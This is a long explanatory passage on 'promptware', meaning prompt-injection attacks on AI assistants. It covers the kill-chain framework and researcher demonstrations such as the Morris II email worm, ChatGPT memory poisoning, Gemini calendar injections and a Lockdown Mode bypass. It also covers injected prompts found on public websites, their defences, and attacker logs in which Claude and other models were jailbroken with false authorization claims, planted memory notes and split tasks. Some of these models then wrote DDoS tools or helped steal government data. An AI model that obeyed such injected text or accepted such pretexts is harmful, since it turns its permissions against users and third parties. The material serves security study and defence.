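Mahesh Babu, of the security company Kodem, reviewed the January version of the kill-chain paper two days after it appeared. Kodem's *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026) calls the malware label evocative but imprecise. Promptware has no executable file, it often persists only by chance, it spreads only if an organisation's systems happen to pass the text along, and its effects depend on permissions. Babu would rather call these attacks "agentic application exploits".

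Some of these objections would also exclude conventional malware. Viruses have spread as macros, which are short programs inside documents, and most malware is limited by the permissions of the account it runs under.

The objection about chance is stronger. An analyst can usually run a conventional program on an isolated computer and record what it does. An analyst who tries a malicious prompt once and sees nothing happen has learned much less, because the prompt might work on the next attempt. Retrieval-independent persistence guarantees only that the model will read the attacker's instructions again, although Brodt and colleagues wrote in January that it guarantees the instructions will run again.

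The chance of failure also grows with each stage. If an attack had five stages and each worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the attack would succeed about 33% of the time. An attacker with a single target would probably fail, but one who emailed 1,000 people could expect about 330 successes, so unreliable promptware could still do as much damage as malware.

The February definition is easier to defend than the January one. It calls promptware an "execution mechanism", which describes how an attacker gets malicious instructions carried out without implying that the prompt is an ordinary program.

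### What the stages add to "prompt injection"

The best argument for a new term is that "prompt injection" describes only how an attack begins. Two applications can be equally easy to inject but carry very different risks if one can only answer questions and the other can transfer money. Kodem agrees with Brodt and colleagues on this point and advises defenders to ask what an attacker could do after gaining influence over the model.

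Defenders who consider each stage separately also have several chances to stop an attack. Mara's assistant could plan its work from her question before opening any email. Instructions in an email then could not make it use a new tool, although they could still distort its answer. It could require her approval before saving a note. It could have access only to the tools needed for the current task, and other software could check whether its outgoing messages repeat suspicious text from incoming ones.

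Brodt and colleagues sorted published defences by stage and found that most research had gone into initial access and privilege escalation. They found only three kinds of defence against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. Every defence that could prevent an attack, rather than just make it less likely or less harmful, also made the application significantly less useful.

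Babu's most important criticism concerns privilege escalation, where Brodt and colleagues treat the model's refusals as the boundary an attacker has to cross. Babu argues that the real boundary is what the surrounding software permits, and that many serious failures require no jailbreak. A commenter on an essay by Brodt and colleagues made a similar point, that an attacker could get a list of an agent's tools and simply use them. The January paper acknowledged that initial access is sometimes enough, but also described a successful jailbreak as "the key to enabling" the later stages.

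McHugh resolves much of this disagreement by distinguishing alignment bypass, which overcomes a refusal, from capability abuse, which misuses permissions that an agent already has. If Mara's assistant sends invoices to customers every day, the attacker needs only capability abuse. Better refusal training might not prevent the theft, but a rule limiting who can receive invoices could.

Babu also asked whether two analysts would assign the same incident to the same stages, since the paper gives no rules for doing so. For example, Brodt and colleagues counted one attack on Gemini as persistent because researchers had put the instructions in an invitation that stayed in the user's calendar. By that standard, almost any attack sent by email is persistent until someone deletes the message, even if the attacker needs it to work only once. The number of stages in an attack is therefore a poor measure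 of its sophistication.

The change from five stages to seven caused another inconsistency. The calendar attack and an earlier email worm had both covered all five of the original stages. In a February essay for the website Lawfare, Brodt and colleagues described the two attacks as demonstrations of the kill chain, but noted that neither included reconnaissance or command and control.

Other researchers have adopted different versions of the framework. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, published in August, still uses the original five stages. *ChainWatch* (2026) uses six to describe attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. In this version, attackers probe the available tools and build trust through harmless requests before they inject anything. Babu had also wanted reconnaissance at the start,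 to cover the choice of target. "Reconnaissance" can therefore refer to research before an attack or to a search by the victim's model after the attack has begun.

The later stages cover things that classifications of prompts leave out. *SoK* (2026) sorts prompt injections by how attackers construct them. It overlaps with the kill chain only in the first two stages, and places persistence, lateral movement and the attacker's objectives outside its scope. McHugh likewise treats the kill chain as a description of an attack over time, and proposes a separate list of components for a single injection, such as its disguise and the route by which stolen data reaches the attacker. An investigator could use the list to compare prompts and the kill chain to work out how far the attack got.

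### Whether jailbreaking a chatbot for oneself counts

Researchers have been inconsistent about whether promptware includes a user jailbreaking a chatbot for their own purposes. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues contrasted promptware with this kind of jailbreaking. But in January 2026 Brodt and colleagues described early "promptware attacks against chatbots" that aimed to obtain information the model had been trained to withhold, such as instructions for illegal activities. They considered the security impact limited because people could generally find the information elsewhere.

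Their own definition suggests leaving these cases out. It requires malicious activity within the application's context that exploits the application's permissions, so it covers prompts that turn an application against its owner or users, whoever typed them. A fraudster who gets ChatGPT to write a phishing email harms people outside the application, and ChatGPT needs no special permissions to write it. Getting a shop's chatbot to grant an unauthorised discount does meet the definition, even when the attacker is a customer using the chatbot.

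The term "promptware" is more useful when it excludes ordinary jailbreaks, because the two need different defences. Limiting an email assistant's permissions can protect Mara, but it doesn't stop a fraudster from using a chatbot to write the payment demands.

That use of chatbots is also more serious than Cohen and colleagues suggested in 2024. They considered harmful information and insults, but criminals can also use a chatbot to do work for them. A fraudster can find sample phishing emails online, but a chatbot can write a hundred new ones, each adapted to its recipient and in a language the fraudster does not speak.

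## Promptware demonstrated by researchers and found in use

Most recorded promptware attacks are demonstrations by security researchers. Evidence of criminals using promptware is newer and much more limited, but it now includes the theft of working credentials from a company in the AI industry.

### A review of 36 attacks

Brodt and colleagues used their seven-stage kill chain to analyse 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They describe the cases as prominent but don't explain how they searched for them or what they left out. Most of their sources are academic papers, researchers' blogs and reports by security companies, all of which tend to cover attacks that worked. A table lists the technique used at each stage of each attack, with a blank where a stage was absent. They explain their classifications in detail for only two cases and don't mention whether a second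 person checked them.

Counting the stages in that table gives these totals:

| Period | Attacks | Four or more stages | Five stages | Average number of stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 (58%) | 3 (25%) | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 (71%) | 6 (29%) | 4.0 |
| Total | 36 | 22 (61%) | 9 (25%) | 3.8 |

Brodt and colleagues give two other figures for attacks with four or more stages, at least 21 in their abstract and at least 15 in their introduction. Fifteen is the count for 2025–26 alone, so the introduction may have left out the seven attacks from 2024. They also write at one point that two attacks from 2024 reached five stages, but their table lists three. The differences are small, and none of the counts includes an attack with six stages.

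They conclude that attacks have steadily covered more of the chain. But most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 figures are based on three attacks. Since 2024, the average number of stages per attack has risen by only 0.2. Some of the growth must also reflect changes in the products, because attackers couldn't plant instructions in an assistant's memory before assistants had that feature.

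The change in targets is clearer. The three attacks from 2023 targeted chatbots that read web pages or images. Of the 21 most recent, seven targeted coding assistants, which can run commands and often have access to passwords, and six targeted workplace tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. In one of the attacks on coding assistants, the security company Trail of Bits showed that text in a bug report could get GitHub Copilot to add a hidden way into a program, in a form that would pass human review.

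Two of the seven stages are rare. Only one attack included reconnaissance, and only two had command and control that worked through the model itself. Attackers who can already run code on a victim's computer have little need to control it through the model. In demonstrations against Anthropic's Claude and the coding agent Devin, researchers used a malicious web page to run code and then installed conventional malware, which carried out the rest of the attack.

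### An email worm and a poisoned memory

Morris II, a worm from March 2024, was the first attack in the review to reach five stages. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi invented it and also coined the term promptware. The attack begins with an email containing a role-play jailbreak and instructions to copy the whole text into outgoing messages. The email stays in the victim's mailbox until an assistant retrieves it while drafting a reply. The assistant then includes a copy in the reply, and the recipient's assistant can do the same. The worm can also steal data or send spam as it spreads.

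Whether such a worm would spread depends on how many people use a vulnerable assistant. Suppose an infected assistant sends 50 emails, 10% of the recipients use a vulnerable assistant, and 10% of those assistants later retrieve the email and copy it. Each infection causes an average of 0.5 new ones, so the outbreak dies out. Inside a company where 60% of recipients use the same assistant, each infection would cause an average of three.

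Brodt and colleagues list the target only as "email assistants" and record no response from a vendor. The attack's inventors proposed a defence that checks for outgoing text closely resembling incoming text.

In October 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT that he could change after it had begun. ChatGPT read a web page with hidden instructions and saved them to its long-term memory, which it loads into every new conversation. The instructions were to visit a page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and follow any commands there. Rehberger could therefore change what a victim's ChatGPT did by editing that public page, and he used this to extract the user's data.

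The attack built on one from a month earlier, in which Rehberger had used ChatGPT's memory to leak data continuously but could not change the instructions. Brodt and colleagues do not report how OpenAI responded to either attack. The only other attack in their review with this kind of remote control is Reprompt, which the security company Varonis demonstrated against Microsoft Copilot in January 2026. Once a user clicked a link, Copilot kept fetching new prompts from the attacker's server. Reprompt's instructions lasted only for that session, whereas Rehberger's remained in memory.

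### Calendar invitations that opened windows

Nassi and colleagues attacked the website, mobile app and Google Assistant versions of Google's Gemini assistant. They put instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, and waited for the user to ask Gemini about those items. They demonstrated 14 scenarios on their own accounts, including deleting calendar events, stealing emails, finding the user's location, and opening the windows and turning on the boiler in a flat.

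In one scenario, the title of an invitation contained an instruction for Gemini to open a Zoom link the next time the user said something like "thank you". Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events. When the user then thanked it, Gemini opened the link, which started a video call that showed the user to the attacker. The delay bypassed the limits that some assistants place on taking actions in the same step as reading outside text.

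Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as posing a high to critical risk, using a method adapted from a security standard for cars. A threat's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Secretly filming someone is therefore critical even if it costs the victim no money. Likelihood is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 3:

- equipment: 3 if a laptop or phone is enough
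- expertise: 3 if a person with little knowledge of computers could do it
- opportunity: 3 if the attack can happen at any time
- knowledge: 2 if the attacker needs the victim's email address
- preparation: 3 if it takes less than a day
- user interaction: 2 if an everyday question sets the attack off

An attack with exactly those scores averages 2.67, and an average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". Combined with a critical impact, that makes the risk critical. But all six scores describe how easy the attack is, so the result would be the same if no criminal had ever tried it. The 73% is therefore best read as a measure of how exposed users were.

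The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to fix them, and later described adding confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers that detect injected prompts. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of all 14 scenarios. It said it had validated the changes through extensive internal testing but gave no success rates. Nassi and colleagues estimated that defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium, using the same rating method as before, but they did not repeat the attacks to check this.

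### A way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, an optional setting that limits connections to outside servers so that an injected prompt has fewer ways to send data out. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes how the security company Check Point bypassed it.

ChatGPT can show a preview of a web page it has written. The preview runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off area meant to keep the page away from the user's data and from outside servers. ChatGPT blocked direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups. Check Point reached an unblocked pop-up function by nesting another frame inside the page. The new window opened outside the sandbox, where Lockdown Mode's restrictions did not apply.

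An attacker could use the flaw to steal conversations or display a fake ChatGPT update containing malware. In the desktop application, the attacker could steal data without the victim clicking anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, before the details became public in November.

This is a borderline case of promptware. The flaw was in the sandbox, and Brodt and colleagues exclude ordinary software exploits from their definition. An attacker could also use a shared conversation or a malicious customised version of ChatGPT instead of a crafted prompt. But OpenAI created Lockdown Mode because it expects some injected prompts to succeed, and the flaw would have let such a prompt do the damage that the setting was meant to prevent.

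A week before Check Point's disclosure, another company, Parameter Labs, described a different flaw in the same preview feature. A victim who opened a shared ChatGPT link and clicked the preview once could lose control of their account.

### What criminals have done

A demonstration proves that an attack was possible on the version of the product tested, but not how often it would succeed against strangers. Researchers know which assistant the victim uses, can ask it the question that triggers the attack, and can try again if nothing happens. The growing number of demonstrations is also poor evidence of growing crime, because that number depends on how many researchers are looking for attacks. Estimating frequency would require records of attacks that researchers did not stage, including the ones that failed.

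Few such records exist, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a clear criminal case. A financially motivated Russian-speaking actor, whom the company calls GTG-50020, had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. In one of those intrusions, the actor stole about 26 gigabytes of data and tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it through extortion or a sale.

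GTG-50020 then targeted the AI industry. An AI vendor, which Anthropic does not name, ran automated evaluations in a sandbox that held login credentials. The actor injected instructions into the sandbox and obtained the credentials, including the vendor's production API keys, the codes that let its software use AI models from several providers at the vendor's expense. The actor automatically switched to the stolen keys and used them to continue attacking the vendor and other targets.

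The same actor attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. After finding one method that worked, the actor repeated it with small changes for each target. The number of companies breached may be much lower than thirty. The actor's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. More than a dozen approaches failed, and Anthropic says none of its own systems were compromised.

The sandbox theft needed little more than two stages of the kill chain, initial access and actions on objective. The account does not mention a planted memory or instructions that spread from one assistant to another. Real attacks may be simpler than researchers' demonstrations even when they do more harm.

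Anthropic saw several actors besides GTG-50020 use prompt injection to steal production keys from "wrapper" services, which sell access to other companies' models through their own software. The actors exploited the way these services had set up LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many models.

These accounts come from one company, and outsiders cannot check most of the details. Anthropic could investigate because the actors were using Claude, so it would probably have missed a similar theft by someone using another model. It also chose the cases because they were notable or new. The cases show that criminals have stolen valuable credentials through prompt injection, but they cannot be used to estimate how many have.

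A better-known loss is weaker evidence of crime because it happened in a game. Players paid to send messages to Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and was instructed not to release the money. Anyone who talked the agent into releasing it could keep it, and in November 2024 someone persuaded Freysa to transfer about $47,000. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real-world financial impact of promptware, but do not mention that it was part of a game.

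The winner pretended to be an administrator and confused the agent about what its transfer function was for. This was the 482nd attempt, so about 0.2% of attempts succeeded. The game shows that real money is at risk when only a model's judgment protects it, and that a large enough crowd may find a way to take it. A bank's customers would not normally get 482 tries, though an attacker with automated software might.

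### Hidden prompts on public websites

In March 2026 Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an analysis of public web pages on which the company's systems had detected injected prompts. The analysis described 12 cases and 22 techniques for hiding or wording the prompts.

The most elaborate page advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. Some of the text was invisible, some was encoded, and some appeared only after the page had loaded. Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and believed it was the first known case of its kind. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an advertisement checker in actual use.

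Other pages contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, buy running shoes, describe a job applicant as extremely qualified, or output the word "cabbage" five million times.

Unit 42 classified the pages by their apparent purpose. The largest group, 28.6%, tried to make the AI produce irrelevant output, and another 14.2% tried to destroy data. Attempts to get past content moderation rank third at 9.5% in the report's text but are 5.5% in its chart. The higher figure is probably right, because the chart's shares then add up to 99.5% instead of 95.5%. For the same reason, the share of pages that hid instructions in HTML tag attributes is probably 19.8% rather than 18.6%.

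These percentages are weak evidence of harm. Unit 42 does not give the total number of pages, so 14.2% could be a handful or thousands. It also rated severity by intent, so a hidden comment instructing AI agents to delete their databases counts as critical even if whoever wrote it was joking and no agent that read the page had a database to delete. The instructions were not hidden on 37.8% of the pages.

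A larger search, which Google published in April 2026, found mostly amateurs. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of injected prompts. Most of the matches came from articles about prompt injection, so Google had Gemini judge whether each one was out of place on its page and then had people check the results.

Many of the remaining pages contained pranks, such as an instruction to change the tone of a conversation. Some authors wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. One author tried to keep AI agents away by sending them to a page that never finished loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and they were less sophisticated than attacks researchers had published in 2025. It also found commands to delete a user's files, which it considered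 unlikely to work.

The number of malicious pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google interprets this as growing interest among attackers, which is plausible, but it does not say how many pages there were, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands. Some of the pages it counted as malicious looked like experiments or pranks.

The security company Forcepoint ran a similar search and published its results in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten examples from live websites. Like Google, Forcepoint searched for familiar wording that a careful attacker would avoid, such as an order to ignore previous instructions.

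The searches covered public web pages, so they also could not have found many of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated. Morris II arrives by email, and the Gemini attacks came through calendars and private documents. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media. The scans are good evidence that people are planting prompts on the web and that most of the prompts are crude. To learn how often the prompts work, someone would need to know which agents read each page and what they did next, and the companies that run the agents hold most of that information.

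### Defences and their costs

Defenders can try to interrupt an attack at almost any stage. Brodt and colleagues compared types of defence by how much each restricts an application and how much work it takes to build and maintain. The table gives some examples.

| Stage | Defence | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Filter incoming text for injected instructions | Little effect on users, but developers must keep updating it |
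| Initial access | Use separate models for the user's request and for outside content | Much less flexible conversation |
| Privilege escalation | Require several models to agree before acting | Slower, and the models may make the same mistake |
| Reconnaissance | None found | |
| Persistence | Ask the user before saving anything to memory | An extra step, and users may approve by mistake |
| Persistence | Keep resetting the system and its stored data | The assistant loses continuity between sessions |
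| Command and control | Filter any instructions that the model fetches | Developers must keep updating it |
| Lateral movement | Check whether outgoing text copies incoming text | Little effect on users, but works only after the first infection |
| Lateral movement | Allow only the tools needed for the current step | Less flexible, and hard to build |
| Actions on objective | Run the assistant's actions in a sandbox | The assistant can do much less |
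| Actions on objective | Plant fake records and raise an alarm if they leave | Little effect on users, but reveals a theft only after the data has been accessed |

These are Brodt and colleagues' judgments about each type of defence, and they did not test how many attacks each would stop. Using several together should help. If three defences each stopped 80% of attacks and failed independently, only 0.8% of attacks would get past all three. But they often won't fail independently, because an attacker can revise a prompt until it gets past all of them.

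Input filters are popular because users hardly notice them, but they can check only what they can read. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) describes a technique that keeps malicious instructions encrypted until they are inside an environment the system trusts. The technique resembles a weakness that Ball and colleagues proved in theory, in which the model can unlock a message that its filter cannot.

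Training models to ignore injected instructions has worked better in tests, at least against familiar attacks. Five of the six models that Ye and colleagues tested as agents almost never obeyed a standard injected command, but this result does not reliably predict how they would handle a new one.

Google no longer describes indirect prompt injection as a problem it can solve permanently. Gavish (2026), who works on Google's AI security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on", partly because models keep gaining more automation and reading more kinds of content.

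If some injected prompts will always succeed, limiting what the assistant can do afterwards is the more dependable protection. A rule that stops an assistant from sending data to unknown servers works however persuasive the prompt is, but the rule has to be complete and someone has to maintain it. Salesforce's Agentforce, an AI system that handles customer records, would send data only to approved web domains. In a 2025 attack, researchers paid $5 for an approved domain whose registration had expired and could then receive customer data there. Lockdown Mode failed in a similar way, through a pop-up function in a feature unrelated to the model.

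Both flaws were ordinary software mistakes, which developers can find and fix permanently, whereas a repair to refusal training that stops one prompt may not stop the next. OpenAI says Lockdown Mode reduces the risk of data theft "at the expense of disabling or limiting some useful features", as The Hacker News reported. People who rely on ChatGPT to browse the web and work with their other accounts lose the most by turning it on, but they are also the people an injected prompt could harm most.

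## Attackers' own records and the trade in jailbreaks and stolen access

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code save their conversations on the user's computer. If a criminal leaves those files where other people can read them, researchers can see what the criminal asked for, when the model refused and what the criminal tried next. Researchers can also learn from criminal forums, where people advertise jailbreaks, chatbots without safeguards and cheap access to other people's accounts.

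### How Cisco Talos got its logs

In August 2026 Cisco Talos published a study of prompt logs from attackers using Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, Nick Biasini of Talos said the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake.

Talos concluded that safeguards "did not provide much protection" and that most of the attackers got models to comply. It calls its collection of logs significant but does not disclose how many it holds, how many people wrote them or what period they cover, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. They also cannot use the case studies to compare companies, because the studies usually refer to "AI" or "the model" without naming a product.

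The collection also leaves out many kinds of misuse. A fraudster who asks for a phishing email on a chatbot's website leaves no such file, so the logs over-represent programming and hacking. They over-represent careless people too. Someone who gives up after one refusal leaves little for a researcher to notice, so the logs would make safeguards look weaker than they are.

Some of the people in the logs may have done nothing wrong. Talos found it hard to tell whether those who claimed to be testing security had a client or had invented one to persuade the model. One workspace listed the systems the user could test, those that were off limits, and the reward for each type of flaw. It also contained more than 40 findings with draft reports, and Talos thought it belonged to a legitimate bug hunter.

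### The excuses attackers used

Talos found that many attackers said they owned the equipment they were targeting. Others said they were taking part in a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into systems the organisers have set up for the purpose. Talos found no ciphers or other elaborate techniques. One Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly called the work a contest while trying to watch live surveillance cameras without an account. The AI assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions for this person in two long sessions.

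Some attackers claimed authorization in advance so they would not have to argue for it in every conversation. A Russian-speaking fraudster saved a note in the model's memory that described the user as a penetration tester and every target as "pre-approved". The note would load in each new session. Promptware can also persist through saved memory, but here the user planted the instructions in their own assistant.

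The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus split each break-in among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the full plan, and wrote the instructions with neutral verbs instead of openly malicious ones. Talos found almost no sign of refusals. It also found evidence of successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia.

These methods fit the theoretical problem in which an honest user and a liar send the same words. The absence of ciphers is less informative, because simple excuses may have been enough, or people who use more complicated methods may also be better at hiding their files.

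Models sometimes refused. When one user asked for a test of a company's systems, the model asked for a link to a bug bounty or a written agreement. A Brazilian operator was refused help with a phishing form and an exploit for a live website, but got help with password attacks in other conversations after writing something like "it's my own site". A Spanish-speaking attacker gave up on a model that kept refusing and switched to one without safeguards. The attacker's agent then copied a database of more than 1,300 users from an application on the messaging service Telegram.

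### A late objection and a withdrawn one

One user in the logs wanted tools for a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a server with traffic from many devices. The user claimed to be testing protection for a home network. The model asked some questions about the target, then wrote the tools.

The user then complained that devices were not connecting properly and mentioned Android televisions. Talos believes this person already controlled nearly 2,000 of them. When the model began to object, the user replied that the devices were virtual machines simulating real traffic. The model kept objecting, but it had already produced a basic working tool.

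The objections still made the work harder for the attacker, who understood little about programming and needed the model for every repair, so each repair meant another argument with it. Talos says that safeguards accomplished little even when they engaged, which is true of the original tool but less true of the attempts to improve it.

In another case, a man wanted to find out which of tens of millions of old email addresses still worked. His system sent each address a real message disguised as an account update and recorded whether it arrived. The model objected that many of the recipients had never signed up for his service and called the plan "phishing-adjacent".

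He answered that the service had once had about 50 million users and that the addresses were theirs. The model accepted this and wrote that "the ethical question evaporates". It also suggested that the names of other companies on the lists were just labels his staff had chosen. He had not offered that explanation, and elsewhere he had described the lists as separate audiences, including 20 million customers of a shopping company.

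This failure differs from the problem of identical requests because the conversation itself contained evidence against the user's claim, so a model could have detected the contradiction without checking anyone's identity. Talos also found complaints from 2009 to 2011 that the same service had taken members' address books and sent invitations to their contacts.

### How much the attacker's skill mattered

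According to Talos, novices could build malicious tools with AI but struggled to improve them, while skilled attackers built tools that pushed "the bounds of what we thought possible". The bulk mailer falls somewhere between the two groups. He understood email delivery well but left almost all the programming to the model, sometimes telling it only "u do it". The messages failed a standard authentication check throughout the period the logs cover, and Gmail eventually limited how many it would accept. Much of the model's work was repairing problems that its own earlier changes had caused.

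A French-speaking operator used AI to build a tool that exploited React2Shell, a flaw in the React website toolkit, and collected passwords and keys. The tool's target list contained 9,180 hosts, and the files Talos recovered held data from 54 of them, or about 0.6%. Talos rated the operator as better at running break-ins than at programming. The Brazilian operator's password tool tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login.

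The finding about skill is plausible, but Talos judged both skill and results from largely the same files, so a person whose project failed would tend to look unskilled. A stronger test would compare attackers using records of their ability from before they had AI.

AI's role in an attack is also easy to overstate. One attacker took over file-sharing programs and used the computers running them to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 connected at once. This attacker used AI to manage servers, but none of the recovered conversations links AI to the mining tools.

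### The theft of Mexican government data

Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found a much fuller record of a single campaign while searching for public traces of hackers' activity. Claims Journal (2026) reported in February that a hacker had used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the records can't each belong to a different living resident.

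The hacker first told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty. When the instructions included deleting logs, Claude objected that in a legitimate bug bounty "you don't need to hide your actions". The hacker then stopped arguing and supplied a detailed guide to penetration testing. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) explains that the guide went into a project file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session, so the hacker did not have to repeat the jailbreak.

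A hacker took about 40 minutes to get past Claude's safeguards, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Claude still refused some requests during the campaign, which lasted from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and reached nine Mexican government agencies. Check Point Research counts 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands that the AI carried out, about five per prompt. The hacker also sent stolen server data to OpenAI's GPT‑4.1 for analysis and gave the results to new Claude sessions.

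Anthropic said it had investigated, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. It accepted that the hacker had jailbroken Claude after probing it continuously. OpenAI also banned the hacker's accounts, but said its tools had not complied with attempts to break its usage policies.

OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with Gambit's technical report from April, as described by Live Science. According to that report, GPT‑4.1 produced 2,597 reports on data from 305 internal servers. OpenAI may have been referring only to requests for help with hacking. The model could have refused those but still summarised the servers' contents, because a request for a summary looks like ordinary office work.

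Some of the Mexican bodies disputed the account. The national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. The files Gambit recovered are stronger evidence than a short denial, but the company had good reason to want attention, as it published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

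A second security company, Dragos, has examined part of the material. Its *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files recovered from the attack on a water utility serving the Monterrey area, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Because Gambit supplied the files, Dragos' analysis offers a second opinion on how the attacker worked but doesn't independently confirm how much data the attacker stole.

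Dragos found that Claude had identified a server connected to the utility's industrial equipment, recognised its importance and tried to get in with lists of likely passwords. The hacker had previously shown no interest in industrial systems and no real knowledge of them. The attempt failed, and Dragos saw no sign that the hacker reached the control systems or used any new techniques. The main advantage was speed. For example, Claude turned a basic program for controlling hacked computers into a much more complete one within two days.

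This case somewhat qualifies Talos' finding that skill limits the result. Claude supplied knowledge the hacker lacked, which was enough to find a valuable target but not to break into it.

### A tutorial that became a product

Posts on criminal forums are less reliable than logs because posters are often trying to build a reputation or find customers. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), written for the security company Cato Networks, traces how a Russian-speaking user called Trim did both within about three months.

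Trim's first post, on 13 March 2026, described six ways to get Claude Opus to produce malware. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the post to 31 March. The methods Maor describes were variations on familiar ones, such as posing as an auditor, beginning with innocent questions, and starting again with a milder request after a refusal. Trim claimed restarting worked 90% of the time. Another forum user replied that the methods worked, but Maor reports no independent test of them.

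Trim wrote that the free tutorial was a way to earn trust and offered nothing for sale, but it in effect advertised a tool that the same user presented in June. The tool, AI Pentest Checker, scans websites for weaknesses using Claude Opus 4.8, the Chinese model GLM‑5 and 14 conventional programs.

There is little evidence that anyone bought the tool, though Maor calls it "commercially deployed". Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and was still looking for partners to help make money from it.

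Trim also advertised that the tool's instructions came from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5. A copy of the system prompt might help an attacker choose words, but it does not undo the model's refusal training or switch off its classifiers. Maor considers the leak enormously important because the system prompt is, in Maor's view, the main control on what Fable 5 refuses, but this is probably an overstatement. Maor includes no response from Anthropic.

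In the first post, Trim directed readers to a seller of black-market Claude keys for $4. For requests that Claude would not answer, Trim suggested other companies' models or, as a last resort, renting a powerful server for $3 an hour to run GLM‑5 with its restrictions removed. Running that server continuously for 30 days would cost $2,160. If a simple excuse is enough to get what they need from Claude, attackers therefore have a strong reason to try that first.

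### Criminal chatbots that run on commercial models

Other sellers offer complete chatbots that they claim to have built for crime. One of the best known is Xanthorox, which its developer announced in October 2024 and later advertised on criminal forums. A subscription cost $300 a month, payable in cryptocurrency. The developer claimed to use custom models on private servers, without relying on companies such as Google or OpenAI.

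In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested the service for the security company Trend Micro. Xanthorox wrote effective malicious code with clear comments, but it could not search the internet, had no information about fairly recent software flaws and had no stolen data to offer. When they asked for its system prompt, it supplied one that instructed the model to ignore all rules and behave like a flirtatious woman.

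That system prompt suggested that Xanthorox relied on someone else's model, since a developer who controlled a model completely would not need to jailbreak it. Its replies also identified it as a version of Google's Gemini Pro. Such replies are unreliable, but Google confirmed to Trend Micro that Xanthorox had been using its models. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) later found that the service ran on several commercial and other outside AI products, and Google disabled the accounts and projects involved.

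WormGPT, an earlier criminal chatbot, reportedly shut down in 2023, but other sellers have reused the name. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* reports that Cato Networks found new versions running on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. The Grok version was a wrapper around the original model, with a jailbreak in the system prompt. Red Hot Cyber's *“Jailbreak as a Service” is Coming* (2025) puts the price of this kind of service at €60 a month.

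Xanthorox's promise of privacy depended on keeping customers' requests away from large companies, but at least some of them went to Google. Sancho and colleagues suspect that its developer left out internet access because Google might have noticed what customers were doing with it. They believe sellers relied on commercial models because the ones criminals could run themselves were not good enough.

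Customers may also be paying for something they could get without a specialist seller. Sancho and colleagues wrote that ordinary commercial chatbots refuse any attempt to generate malicious code, but many of the people in Talos' logs got such code by giving a short excuse. The services mainly offer convenience, since someone else has written the jailbreak and may replace it when it stops working.

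A phishing service called EvilTokens goes further and hides the AI almost completely, so customers don't need to know what a jailbreak is. According to Check Point Research, it steals access to a victim's mailbox, has a model search up to 5,000 emails for payment details, and then drafts fraudulent messages in the victim's style. The search and drafting run on Meta's downloadable Llama models, hosted by a company called Groq, using prompts that present the work as authorised security testing. The service uses an OpenAI model only to translate stolen emails, which probably looks harmless to OpenAI.

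### What a stolen key provides

AI companies charge each request to the account whose API key it carries. Anyone who copies a key can use the model, and business customers often expose their keys by accident in public code, mobile apps and websites.

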